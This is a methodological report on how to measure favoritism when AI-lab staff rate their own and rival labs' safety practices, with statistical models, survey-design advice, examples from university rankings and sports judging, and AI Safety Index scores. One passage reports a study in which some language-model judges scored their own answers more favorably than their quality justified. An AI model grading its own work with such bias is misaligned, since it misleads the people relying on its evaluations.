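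Ecologists have this problem when they test whether populations of plants or animals do best in the places they come from. They move each population to several sites and measure how well it does there. Site quality corresponds to a lab's standing, and a population's general health to a group's leniency. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) compared three tests on simulated data with a real home advantage. With eight populations per experiment, a test that allowed for both site quality and population health detected the advantage 80% of the time. Comparing populations at the same site detected it 68% of the time, and comparing each population's performance at home and away detected it only 9% of the time. Simple differences may therefore be correct on average, but differences in standing or leniency can add so much variation that a real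 effect looks like chance.

AI models that grade one another's writing produce the same kind of table. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine language models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, including their own. In the raw averages, Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both seemed to favor their own answers. The researchers then adjusted for how generous each model was and for how human annotators rated the answers. After this correction, Claude v2 showed almost no bias, but the GPT models still favored their own answers. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality justified.

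### Predicting what staff would say about their own lab

To estimate the effect at a single lab, a researcher can fit the model to the twelve ratings of rivals and use it to predict the four ratings on the diagonal. Lab A's staff gave Lab C a 4. Lab B's staff gave Lab A a 7 and Lab C a 5, a difference of two points. If Lab A's staff saw the same difference between the two labs, they would give their own lab 4 + 2, or 6. They gave it 8, so the own-lab effect is 2. Using a different group or rival for the prediction also gives 6, because the example contains no error. In a real survey the predictions would differ, and the researcher would average them.

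The average of these predictions has a short formula. With n labs, the own-lab effect is

O = own rating − m − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (r + c)

Here m is the average of all ratings of rivals, r is a group's average rating of its rivals minus m, and c is the average rating its lab gets from other labs' staff minus m. In the example, m is 5.5. Lab A's staff give rivals an average of 4, so r is −1.5. Other labs' staff give Lab A an average of 7.33, so c is 1.83, and r + c is 0.33. The formula gives 8 − 5.5 − 1.5 × 0.33 = 2 for Lab A, and 1, 1 and 0 for Labs B, C and D, all correct.

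The factor (n − 1)/(n − 2) corrects for the fact that staff never rate their own lab as a rival. Lab A's staff rate rivals 1.5 points below the overall average, but their true leniency is −1. The other half point arises because their own lab, which has the highest standing, is not among the rivals they rate. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) gives a formula for leniency that corrects for this by combining the ratings a group gives with the ratings it receives. For four labs, leniency is 9/8 of r plus 3/8 of c, which comes to −1 for Lab A's staff.

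Averaging whole rows and columns, with the diagonal included, would wrongly count some of the own-lab effect as leniency and standing. The estimates for the four labs would then be 1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and their average would fall from 1 to 0.75.

Random error also makes the estimated own-lab effects differ more from one another than the true effects do. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny works through a table of six people whose estimated leniencies have a variance of 1.77. Correcting for the noise in each estimate reduces the variance to 1.31. A researcher who finds own-lab effects of 2, 1, 1 and 0 in a real survey should likewise expect the true effects to be closer together.

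### When ratings don't simply add up

The model assumes that a lenient group adds the same number of points to every lab. Some groups may instead use more of the scale, giving higher scores to good labs and lower scores to bad ones. Suppose the staff of Lab A have average leniency and no favoritism, but place every lab 1.5 times as far from 5.5 as other groups do. They give Labs A to D 7.75, 6.25, 4.75 and 3.25, where other groups would give 7, 6, 5 and 4. The model predicts 6.75 for their own lab, so they seem to overrate it by a point. If Lab D's staff had the same habit, they would seem to underrate their own lab by a point.

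This pattern could easily be mistaken for evidence that staff at admired labs are proud and staff at criticized ones are demoralized. Spiliopoulou and colleagues guard against this mistake by using human quality scores for every answer to estimate how strongly each judge's scores respond to differences in quality. A survey of labs would need either outside ratings or enough rival labs to estimate how each group uses the scale.

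Feuds cause a different problem. Kenny uses the term dyadic reciprocity for cases where two people have an especially high or low opinion of each other. If Labs A and B were in a bitter public dispute, each lab's staff might rate the other a point lower. In the example, Lab A's staff would give Lab B 4 instead of 5, and Lab B's staff would give Lab A 6 instead of 7. The estimated own-lab effects for A and B would rise from 2 and 1 to 2.67 and 1.67. Those for C and D would fall from 1 and 0 to 0.67 and −0.33, although neither their staff nor their ratings had changed. One feud has less influence when the survey includes more labs.

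Raters can also favor companies related to their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some models gave extra points to other models from the same developer, and they estimated this effect separately from the extra points models gave themselves. A lab survey could likewise separately estimate favoritism toward companies that share an owner with the respondent's lab, or toward labs where the respondent used to work. Otherwise, favoritism toward a former employer would raise the average rating of rivals and make the own-lab effect look smaller.

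### Raising one's own lab or marking down its rivals

Staff who overrate their own lab and staff who underrate its rivals can produce exactly the same table. Suppose each group adds U points to its own lab and takes D points off every rival. Leaving out error, its ratings are

own lab: L + S + U

rival: L + S − D

Now define a false leniency, L*, equal to L − D. The same ratings become

own lab: L* + S + (U + D)

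rival: L* + S

This is the original model with leniency D points lower and an own-lab effect of U + D. If every group marks its rivals down by half a point, the researcher's estimates of each group's harshness and of how much it overrates its own lab will therefore both be half a point too high. Surveying more staff doesn't help, because every value of D fits the table equally well.

Lab A's staff rate the four labs 8, 5, 4 and 3. Suppose a panel with no ties to any lab rates them 7, 6, 5 and 4. Lab A's staff may be one point harsher than the panel in general and add two points for their own lab. Or they may be only half a point harsher in general, take another half point off each rival and add 1.5 points for their own lab. Both explanations give the same four ratings.

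Separating the two requires a panel of raters who favor none of the labs, and a way to compare the panel's leniency with the staff's. The simplest option is to assume that the panel and the staff would be equally lenient if loyalty did not affect their ratings. That is a strong assumption, since people who evaluate companies for a living may be stricter than people who work at them.

Ratings of Juniper, the invented lab from the previous section, can help separate favoritism from general harshness. If the panel gives Juniper 6 and Lab A's staff give it 5.5, the staff are half a point harsher toward a company that is neither their employer nor a rival. They rate real rivals a full point below the panel, so harshness explains half a point and marking down rivals explains the other half. Harshness alone would also put their rating of their own lab half a point below the panel's, but they rate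 it one point above, so they are adding 1.5 points. This works only if staff judge invented and real companies by the same standard and see the same evidence as the panel. Without the panel, Juniper could show that one group marks rivals down more than another, but not how much all the groups do so.

Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, found a neater way to test whether exam graders favor their own group or mark down others. At the business school of Maastricht University, they told randomly chosen students in each exam to write only their ID number on their answers, while the rest also wrote their names. The same graders marked both kinds of exam. Graders were favoring students of their own nationality if those students did better with their names visible, and marking down students of other nationalities if those students did worse. Across 1,495 exams and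 42 graders, they found favoritism by nationality but no marking down, and neither by gender.

Because the same people graded exams with and without names, leniency couldn't explain the difference. A study of labs could copy this by removing lab names from descriptions of real safety practices and asking some staff to rate those versions. But employees would probably recognize their own lab's practices, and perhaps a famous rival's.

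### Why the number of labs matters more than the number of staff

A survey of 4,000 people at four labs is closer to a study of four cases than of 4,000 when estimating the average own-lab effect, because colleagues share opinions for reasons unrelated to favoritism. For example, Lab B's staff might all think well of Lab C because several popular managers came from there. Surveying another thousand of them would only measure that shared opinion more precisely.

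If the shared opinions have variance Q, individual differences in opinion about a particular lab have variance V, and m people answer at each of n labs, the standard error of the average own-lab effect is

√((Q + V/m)/(n − 1))

This assumes that the opinions in different cells of the table are unrelated. Increasing m reduces only the second term, while increasing n reduces both. The table below uses a Q of 0.64 and a V of 4, so shared opinions typically move a group's rating by 0.8 points and individuals typically differ from their colleagues by 2 points.

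| Labs | Staff per lab | Total staff | Standard error, average effect | Standard error, one lab's effect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Recruiting four times as many people at the same four labs hardly reduces the standard error of the average, but spreading the original 400 people over eight labs cuts it by a third. Adding labs does much less for the estimate of a single lab's effect, because staff have only one employer and any opinion of it they share becomes part of the estimate. In a four-lab survey with these numbers, even Lab A's two-point effect would be less than two standard errors from zero, and with eight labs it would be only just over two. A survey like this can probably show that staff overrate their employers in general, but showing that one lab's staff are more biased than another's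 would be difficult.

Blanquart and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about populations of plants and animals. For a fixed number of measurements, it was always best to study as many populations as possible, with only one individual from each population in each place. A survey of labs shouldn't go that far, since one employee is not a representative sample and would have no privacy. But if a research team can collect either 300 more replies from labs already in the survey or 50 from a new one, it should usually choose the new lab.

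A survey needs at least three labs to estimate each lab's favoritism separately. In the two-lab example from the first section, Lab A's staff gave 8 to A and 5 to B, while Lab B's staff gave 6 to A and 7 to B. The average own-lab effect is 2, but the researcher can't work out how much of it comes from each lab or how much is error. The number of labs a survey can include is also limited, because few companies develop the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine.

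In a survey of nine labs, each group could rate only its own employer and two rivals, which would fill 27 cells of the table instead of 81. Blanquart and colleagues found that when the number of populations is fixed, testing each one at home and in two other places is nearly as good as testing it everywhere. With enough respondents, a survey can do better by assigning different rivals to different colleagues, so that each person has a short list but every cell gets some answers.

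### A permutation test

A researcher also needs to know whether chance could have produced an own-lab effect as large as the one observed. A permutation test can check this without assuming normally distributed errors. It compares the effect under the true pairing of staff and employers with the effect under every other possible pairing.

The ratings on the diagonal of the example add up to 8 + 7 + 7 + 4 = 26. Now pretend that Lab A's staff work at Lab B and vice versa, while the other two groups stay put. The four "own" ratings then add up to 5 + 7 + 7 + 4 = 23. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four groups to different labs, including the true one.

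| Sum of the four ratings | Number of assignments |
|---:|---:|
| 22 | 11 |
| 23 | 6 |
| 24 | 4 |
| 25 | 2 |
| 26 | 1 |

Only the true assignment gives 26. If staff treated their employer like any other lab, and errors were equally likely to raise or lower any rating in the table, the true assignment would have a 1 in 24 chance of coming first, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

Leniency and standing can't affect this result. Every assignment takes exactly one rating from each row and one from each column, so every sum includes all four leniencies and all four standings. In the example, the leniencies always add 0 and the standings 22, so anything above 22 comes from own-lab effects. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) gives the general form of this argument. Subtracting each row's average and each column's average from a table, then adding back the overall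 average, makes every row and column sum to zero. This changes every assignment's sum by the same amount, so the order of the assignments stays the same.

With few labs, the test can't produce a very small p-value. The lowest possible value is 1/6 with three labs, 1/24 with four, 1/120 with five and 1/720 with six. Three labs can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if every employee gives their own lab 10 and every rival 0. Four labs can reach it only if the researcher decides in advance to test for overrating alone. A test that also allows for staff underrating their own lab doubles the lowest value from 1/24 to 1/12. Five labs are therefore a sensible minimum.

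The test is also weak when the bias is concentrated at one lab. If Lab A's staff added two points to their own lab's rating and no other lab's staff had an own-lab effect, the diagonal would add up to 24. Six of the 24 possible assignments keep Lab A's staff at Lab A, and all six would give that same total. The p-value would therefore be 1/4, even though the bias at Lab A was as large as before.

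Moving whole groups of respondents among the labs keeps together the opinions that colleagues share. Shuffling individuals breaks those opinions up, so a result could look significant merely because Lab B's staff have an unusual view of Lab C. With 400 respondents, there are also vastly more ways to shuffle individuals than to move groups, so the p-value could be tiny.

*A permutation test for matching and its asymptotic distribution* describes the same comparison for pairs of observations and provides an approximation for cases with too many pairings to count. A survey of labs wouldn't need the approximation, because even nine labs have only 362,880 possible assignments, which a computer can check in seconds.

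### Missing labs and unequal samples

Some labs will probably refuse to take part, but other labs' staff can still rate them. Those ratings form a column in the table without a matching row, and they are worth keeping. Suppose Lab C's staff don't answer. Lab C's column still contains a 4 from Lab A's staff and a 5 from each of the other two groups, which shows that Lab A's staff are a point harsher. Fitting the model to the remaining ratings gives the correct own-lab effects of 2, 1 and 0 for Labs A, B and D.

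The true average for the three remaining labs is 1. Simple column differences still average 1, but simple row differences now average 1.22, because Lab C counts as a rival but never as anyone's own lab. The permutation test is affected more. Lab C has no staff in the survey to assign, so standing cancels only if the researcher also drops Lab C's column. That leaves three labs, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/6.

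A missing lab can also skew the average. If labs with defensive managers are more likely to refuse, and their staff are more biased, the survey will underestimate the own-lab effect for the industry. No calculation on the remaining ratings can correct this, so the survey report should name the labs that refused.

Some labs may send many more replies than others. If 900 people answered at Lab A and 100 at each of the others, weighting every person equally would give an average own-lab effect of 1.67, because three-quarters of the respondents work at the lab with the largest effect. Weighting every lab equally would give 1, which describes the average lab rather than the average respondent. This second average is usually more useful for comparing labs, and its weights don't depend on how many staff each company persuaded to reply, but a lab with only a few replies can add a lot of noise.

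### Several answers from the same person

When 400 people each rate four labs, the 1,600 ratings are not independent, because a generous person rates all four labs higher. Ignoring this can make the results look either too certain or not certain enough.

Suppose 100 people answer at a lab, and personal generosity and the remaining individual differences in each rating both have a variance of 1. The difference between their rating of their own lab and their average rating of three rivals has a standard error of 0.115, because each person's generosity cancels out. Treating the ratings as independent would overstate the standard error at 0.163. The group's average rating of its rivals, which the researcher uses to estimate leniency, also has a standard error of 0.115, but treating the ratings as independent would understate it at 0.082.

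A standard remedy is to resample people instead of ratings. The researcher draws a new set of respondents at random from each lab, allowing repeats, keeps all of each person's answers, and recalculates the own-lab effects. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the estimates depend on which employees happened to reply, but not how much they depend on opinions that colleagues share, since every new sample from Lab B contains the same shared opinion of Lab C.

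With a single measure, a special opinion of one target looks the same as measurement error, as Nestler and colleagues note. Asking several questions helps a little to tell them apart, and Kenny recommends measuring the same thing in two ways or at two times. If Lab B's staff rate Lab C unusually high on both overall risk management and willingness to delay a release, and do so again six months later, the opinion is probably real. A high rating that appears only once is more likely to be noise.

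## What cross-ratings have shown among universities and other rival groups

Academics have been rating one another's departments since at least 1925, and researchers have collected similar ratings from sports judges, ethnic groups and factory workers. These studies give a rough idea of how large favoritism toward one's own lab might be and how people behave when they know their ratings will affect a published result.

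### Academics rating departments

The sociologists Theodore Caplow and Reece McGee studied how universities hire in *The Academic Marketplace* (1958). According to Jencks's *Universities 'On the Make' Emphasize Production Line of Scholarly Research*, they based the book on interviews with the chairman and one colleague of each professor who had left voluntarily. Department heads tended to place their own department near the top of its field. Such answers can prove that some heads are wrong even without an outside measure of quality. If twelve heads each say that their department is in the top five, at least seven of them are mistaken, though the answers don't show which ones.

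In *Principles of Organization* (1964), Caplow reported a study in which members of organizations ranked sets of six similar ones, including their own. According to a 1972 summary by the sociologist Robert Merton, members of 33 kinds of organization, from dance studios to banks, overestimated their own organization's prestige about eight times as often as they underestimated it, compared with outsiders' judgments. They largely agreed with outsiders about the other organizations. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided result. The top organization in a set can only be ranked too low and the bottom one only too high, but these limits roughly cancel out. However, counting mistakes doesn't show how large they are, because moving one's own organization from fourth to third counts the same as moving it from sixth to first.

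Early rankings of university departments relied heavily on department chairmen. In 1957 Hayward Keniston asked chairmen to list the strongest departments in their field. According to Collier's *Economics Departments and University Rankings by Chairmen*, a department received 15 points for each first place, down to 1 point for each fifteenth place. If 20 chairmen replied, a department could receive at most 300 points, so a chairman who put their own department first instead of leaving it off the list would add 15 points, or 5% of the maximum. Allan Cartter criticized this reliance on chairmen and also surveyed senior and junior scholars for an assessment that the American Council on Education published in 1966.

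A larger assessment in 1982 measured loyalty to a former department. The National Academies' *Summary and Discussion* covers its ratings of 522 doctoral programs in nine humanities fields. Academics rated the quality of each program's faculty from 0 to 5 and reported where they had earned their highest degree. In every field, alumni rated their old program higher than other raters did. The difference averaged 0.5 points, equivalent to one point on a 0-to-10 scale, and ranged from 0.25 in French to 0.80 in philosophy. General leniency probably explains little of this, because alumni of one program count as outsiders when they rate the others.

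Alumni may also have known more about their old programs than other raters did. Raters who knew a faculty's work well scored it about 0.4 points higher, on average, than raters who knew it less well. Both this gap and the gap between alumni and other raters were largest in philosophy and English, so part of what looks like loyalty may come from familiarity.

The organizers also tested how information affects ratings. Most raters received a list of each program's faculty, but a random tenth did not. In eight of the nine fields, the raters who saw the names gave slightly lower scores. The National Academies suggest that a few famous professors can make a department seem distinguished until raters see who else works there. The two groups weren't perfectly comparable, because raters without the names skipped more programs. A survey of AI labs could still run a similar test by giving a random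 half of respondents a page of facts about each rival. If those facts substantially changed the ratings of rivals, ignorance would explain part of the lead that staff give their own lab.

Alumni ratings had little influence on the final results. After the National Academies removed them, 485 of the 522 averages stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point, and none changed by as much as 0.2. Alumni made up a small share of any program's raters, and only 33 of the 106 English programs had any alumni raters.

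The closest university study to a cross-rating survey of labs is *Self‐ and Peer‐Assessment Disparities in University Ranking Schemes* (2008), which analyzed Australian academics' ratings and rankings of disciplines at their own and other universities. Academics rated and ranked their own universities higher than other people did. The paper calls this a "leniency effect", but it corresponds to this report's own-lab effect, not to general leniency. The evidence that this tendency differs between lower-ranked and higher-ranked universities was weaker.

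### The US News survey and strategic scoring

An employee who overrates their lab may sincerely believe the rating, or they may be scoring strategically, which means giving a rating they don't believe so as to change the result. Someone can do this even in a completely anonymous survey, so it differs from wanting to look loyal. US News & World Report's college rankings give university leaders a reason to score strategically. The magazine asks presidents, provosts and deans of admissions to rate the academic quality of other colleges, and in the 2000s their answers made up 25% of a college's score.

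The Duke Chronicle's *Rankings' critics question peer index* (2002) reported a poll in which 7% of college presidents said they had marked rivals down to make their own college look better. If 7% of raters took a full point off a college, its average would fall by only 0.07. But the true share may be higher, since people tend to underreport embarrassing behavior. A college's closest competitors also have the most reason to mark it down.

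In June 2009 Catherine Watt, an administrator at Clemson University in South Carolina, described the practice at a conference. Goldman's *Clemson/US News Ranking Recap* reproduces the claim that Clemson's officials rated "all programs other than Clemson below average". Watt was also confident that Clemson's president was not the only one to do this. The university called the reported remarks outrageous, and Watt later said reporters had missed the point of the talk.

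Clemson then released some of its forms. Inside Higher Ed reported that the president, James Barker, had given Clemson a 4 out of 5. He gave 18 other universities a 3, 94 a 2 and 126 a 1, and answered "don't know" for another 21. The other universities he scored averaged 1.55, almost two and a half points below Clemson. Barker said "I'm a hard grader", but hard grading would have lowered Clemson's score too.

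Clemson's provost, Dori Helms, also gave Clemson a 4 in 2008, but gave at least 29 universities the same score or better. A researcher who looked only at the scores the two officials gave their own university would find no difference between them, even though they rated its rivals differently.

Barker's scores could still have been sincere. Barker denied trying to influence the ranking and said that the question was about undergraduate education and that Clemson did this better than anyone. Under questioning, Barker added that wealthier universities had an advantage and that an idea of efficiency had probably affected the scores. The term "academic quality" is vague enough to allow that reading. Barker also acknowledged some bias as Clemson's president and a former student. Scores like these can come from an attempt to influence the ranking, loyalty or an unusual definition of quality, and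 the scores alone don't show which.

Later that summer, Inside Higher Ed requested forms from 48 other public universities and received full or partial records from 18. Leaders at 15 of the 18 had rated their own university "distinguished", the highest score. The 15 universities ranged from the University of California, Berkeley, ranked 21st, to the University of Missouri, ranked 96th. The president of the University of Florida, then ranked 49th, gave it the same rating as Harvard, Stanford and MIT and rated no other university in Florida above "good". Berkeley's chancellor rated most of the University of California's campuses "distinguished" but gave leading public universities in other states a lower score, which suggests that favoritism can extend to institutions with the same owner.

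Inside Higher Ed found little of the outright manipulation that Watt had described. Even the strangest form, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had another explanation. The university rated itself and the New School "distinguished", Arizona State "marginal" and 260 others, including Harvard and MIT, "adequate". The vice provost who filled out the form for the provost thought the question was impossible to answer and took "adequate" as a neutral reply meaning good enough. These 18 universities may not be typical, because 22 of the others said they hadn't kept copies of their forms.

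A survey of AI labs could test for strategic scoring directly. The researcher would tell a randomly chosen half of each lab's respondents that their answers will count toward a published ranking, tell the other half that theirs will not, and keep both promises. Suppose the first half rate their own lab 2.5 points above its rivals and the second half rate it 1.5 points above. The one-point difference would be a response to the ranking. The remaining 1.5 points could include sincere favoritism, inside knowledge and real differences between the labs.

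US News uses a simpler protection, discarding some of the highest and lowest scores, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools* (2009). This works best against a few extreme raters who skew the average in both directions, whereas own-lab favoritism skews it in only one. Suppose a lab's own staff give it a 9 and staff of four other labs give it 6, 6, 5 and 3. Dropping the 9 and the 3 leaves an average of 5.67, but the four outside groups gave it an average of 5. Dropping the lowest score also removes the 3, which may have come from the best-informed critics. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* includes a similar warning that excluding extreme scores "may come at a real cost".

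### Barring votes for one's own institution

Some surveys don't let people rate their own institution. In the 1982 assessment, raters in four of the humanities fields were given every program to rate except their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Panel, Panel, on the Mall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes a later national assessment that sent surveys about each program to 200 academics and asked none of them to rate their own institution.

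Such a rule matters more when there are few institutions. If 400 people rate a university and its president adds two undeserved points, the average rises by 0.005. In a survey of five labs that gives each lab's staff equal weight, a lab whose staff add two points to their own lab's score gains 0.4. If every lab's staff add the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A lab gains an advantage only if its staff inflate its score more than other labs' staff inflate theirs.

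Barring people from rating their own lab doesn't stop them from marking down rivals, and it makes each rating of a rival count for more. It also leaves marking down rivals as the only way they can help their own lab come first. Suppose five groups rate each lab, and the staff of one lab take two points off every competitor. This lowers each competitor's average by 0.4. If each lab's own staff can't rate it, only four groups remain and the average falls by 0.5.

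Under this rule, people can still favor their former institutions, as the alumni ratings show. The rule can also distort the comparison when some groups rate more generously than others. In the four-lab example from the previous section, Labs A and C have standings of 7 and 5, a difference of 2 points. Without their own staff's votes, they average 7.33 and 4.67, a difference of 2.67. Lab A's average is higher than its standing because it loses harsh raters, and Lab C's is lower because it loses generous ones. The rating model corrects for differences in generosity, but a simple average doesn't.

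The main drawback for a study of favoritism is that no ratings of people's own institutions remain. The 1982 assessment could measure raters' loyalty to a former department but, in those four fields, not to their current one. A survey of AI labs can avoid this by asking staff to rate their own lab but ranking the labs only on rivals' ratings. Respondents should know this in advance, because it removes their main reason to inflate their own lab's score.

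### Judges scoring athletes from their own country

Favoritism is easier to measure in sports judging than in university rankings because several judges score the same performance. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the scores that Olympic judges gave their compatriots with the scores that other judges gave the same performances. Judges gave athletes from their own countries higher scores than the other judges did. Differences in ability between athletes can't explain this, because everyone was judging the same jump or routine.

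The bias is small in points but large relative to normal disagreement among judges. Science Norway describes a later study of ski jumping in which judges' scores for a single jump had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. For one country's judges, the nationalistic bias was 0.22 points, about three-quarters of that. A survey of labs should likewise report own-lab effects alongside the typical disagreement among raters. An extra half point would be large if raters usually agreed to within a few tenths, but small if they often differed by three points.

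Zitzewitz also found signs that judges scored strategically, varying their bias according to how much was at stake, how closely people were watching and how subjective the score was. Sincere admiration for an athlete wouldn't obviously depend on who was watching, so a bias that changes with scrutiny is probably partly calculated. Some judges may also face pressure from their national federations. In 2002 a French figure-skating judge said hers had pressed her to favor a Russian pair over the Canadians.

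The way a sport selects its judges may also affect their behavior. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes Zitzewitz's comparison of ski jumping and figure skating. In ski jumping, the international federation chose Olympic judges and tended to pick the least biased. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges and picked the most biased. Ski-jumping judges showed less nationalism in minor competitions, perhaps because they wanted to be chosen for the Olympics, while skating judges showed more. If AI labs chose which of their employees could answer a survey, they would have a reason to pick loyal ones, as the national skating federations did, and employees who hoped to be chosen would have a reason to seem loyal.

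The other judges don't always provide an unbiased comparison. Zitzewitz found that ski-jumping judges compensated for the nationalism of others on the panel, while skating judges appeared to trade votes and score in blocs. Suppose a jump deserves 18 points and a judge from the jumper's country awards 18.4. If the other judges expect this and award 17.9, the gap is 0.5, although the compatriot added only 0.4. If two skating judges have agreed to support each other's athletes, their scores will be closer together and the gap will understate their favoritism. Like the ski-jumping judges, staff of rival labs might mark Lab A down because they expect its own staff to be generous.

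A judge may score many athletes from their own country, and each performance lets researchers compare that judge's score with the other judges' scores. A lab has only one safety record but makes many decisions, so researchers could ask staff at every lab to rate several recent model releases or responses to safety incidents at each company. If staff consistently rated their own lab's decisions more favorably than outsiders did, that would be stronger evidence of favoritism than a single overall score, although staff might know more about each decision at their own lab.

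### Ethnic groups, cadets and factory departments

Marilynn Brewer and Donald Campbell published a much larger set of cross-ratings in 1976. They surveyed 50 people from each of 30 ethnic groups in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania about their own group and several others. Nearly all the groups rated themselves more favorably than they rated the others. But the groups with the highest opinion of themselves were no more likely than the rest to keep their distance from outsiders.

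As the previous section noted, overrating one's own lab and underrating its rivals can produce identical tables. Brewer and Campbell separately measured how people felt about other groups, partly by asking how closely they would be willing to associate with them. A survey of lab staff could ask whether they would work at each rival or recommend it to a friend. If staff rate their own lab two points too high but would happily join its competitors, pride is a more likely explanation than hostility. But staff may have other reasons to refuse, such as pay or having to move, so these answers can only supplement ratings from an independent panel.

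A group's status also affects how much it favors itself. Brauer (2001) describes a review of experiments in which groups that scored higher on a task favored themselves more than groups that scored lower. In 1999, Jennifer Boldry and Deborah Kashy used the social relations model to study student cadets, among whom older students outrank younger ones. They also found that the pattern of favoritism depended on status.

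Brown and colleagues studied departments in a paper factory in 1986. Workers favored their own department, but how strongly they identified with it predicted their bias only weakly and inconsistently. Perceived conflict with another department predicted it more reliably. Asking lab employees how attached they feel to their company therefore can't replace asking them to rate it and its rivals. If attachment and bias had a correlation of 0.2, for example, attachment would account for only 4% of the variation in bias. It may be more useful to ask staff which labs they see as in conflict with their own and check whether they give those labs the lowest scores.

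### What to expect from AI labs

The alumni figure of one point on a ten-point scale is a reasonable but rough starting guess for the average own-lab effect. Current employees might be more biased than alumni because their income and friendships depend on the company, or less biased because they see its problems every day. With the invented variances from the previous section, a one-point average effect would be about twice its standard error in a survey of four labs and about three times in a survey of eight.

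Status makes it harder to predict which lab's staff will be the most biased. The experiments on winning groups suggest that staff of the most admired lab will favor it most. But outsiders may already rate that lab near the top of the scale, which leaves its staff little room to rate it higher. Berkeley and Missouri both gave themselves the highest possible score, but Missouri's was much further above its reputation. The Australian ratings only weakly support either pattern.

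Staff of admired labs may also see larger differences among other companies. *How the Basis for Status Perceptions Varies with Perceiver Status* (2022) proposes that members of higher-status organizations do this, and supports the idea with ratings of US law schools. This is the stretched use of the rating scale described in the previous section, and at a leading lab it can be mistaken for favoritism.

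Favoritism needn't prevent people from agreeing about which institutions are best. When the National Academies randomly divided the 1982 raters into two groups, the groups' average scores for faculty quality correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 in the nine fields. In a repeat survey of 11 mathematics programs, ratings changed by less than 0.1 on average. Staff of AI labs might similarly agree on how to rank the labs they don't work for, and those ratings could be useful even if their ratings of their own employers are not.

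Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, however. The same academics gave higher scores to programs whose work they knew better, and the correlation between familiarity and ratings of faculty quality was at least 0.93 in every field. They may have known good programs better because good work attracts attention, or they may have mistaken fame for quality. Employees of AI labs read many of the same news stories about their competitors, so they could share a mistaken opinion of one.

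There are also far fewer leading AI labs than universities. Alumni hardly affected the 1982 averages because they were a small share of the raters, but in a survey of five labs, each lab's staff would make up a fifth of the raters. With so few groups, staff may guess which lab gave a low score, and managers may react, so even anonymous raters could have reasons to avoid offending a powerful competitor.

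Professors may benefit when their university's ranking improves, since recruitment may get easier or applications may rise, but they don't own shares in the university as many lab employees do in their lab. University data therefore can't show how much equity adds to favoritism. Comparing employees with large and small holdings at the same lab would help, though those with the most shares often joined early and may have believed in the company more from the start.

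Staff who move between rival labs resemble the alumni in the 1982 assessment, except that some leave because they have lost confidence in the company, whereas most alumni left because they had finished their degrees. If a tenth of Lab B's staff came from Lab A and each adds one point to Lab A's score out of loyalty, Lab B's average rating of Lab A rises by 0.1. If they left unhappy and each takes off two points, the average falls by 0.2.

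## What outside ratings of AI labs measure and how far they agree

Two organizations already publish ratings that could replace the independent panel a cross-rating survey needs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, runs the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the safety policies that companies have published. Neither organization belongs to a lab, but their ratings could still be inaccurate or biased, so a researcher should check what the ratings measure before using them to judge insiders.

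### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute released the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute first selected 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. An indicator is a specific practice or result, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release or how well it does on safety benchmarks. The institute then chose nine companies, mainly those that have released some of the most capable models, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

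The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey that they emailed to the companies. Seven outside experts read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, so all nine could have failed or earned an A. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

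The table shows the overall scores and the grades in four of the six domains, leaving out Current Harms and Governance & Accountability. Existential Safety covers how well a company is preparing to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Information Sharing |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
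| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades, which are rounded down. Anthropic got a C+ overall because its score was 0.04 points short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI failed because its score was 0.05 points short of a D-.

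Weighting the domains equally also affects the result. The ten indicators in Information Sharing together count as much as the four in Existential Safety. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points overall, but the two have the same grade in Existential Safety and Risk Assessment. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI would therefore see less difference between them than the overall scores suggest.

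The institute published three earlier editions. The first, in 2024, had 42 indicators. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* lists its scores for Anthropic (2.13) and Google DeepMind (1.55). The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23, Meta 1.06, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. Fortune (2025) reported the same top three in December 2025, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By July 2026, Meta had moved from sixth to fourth place and xAI from fourth to seventh.

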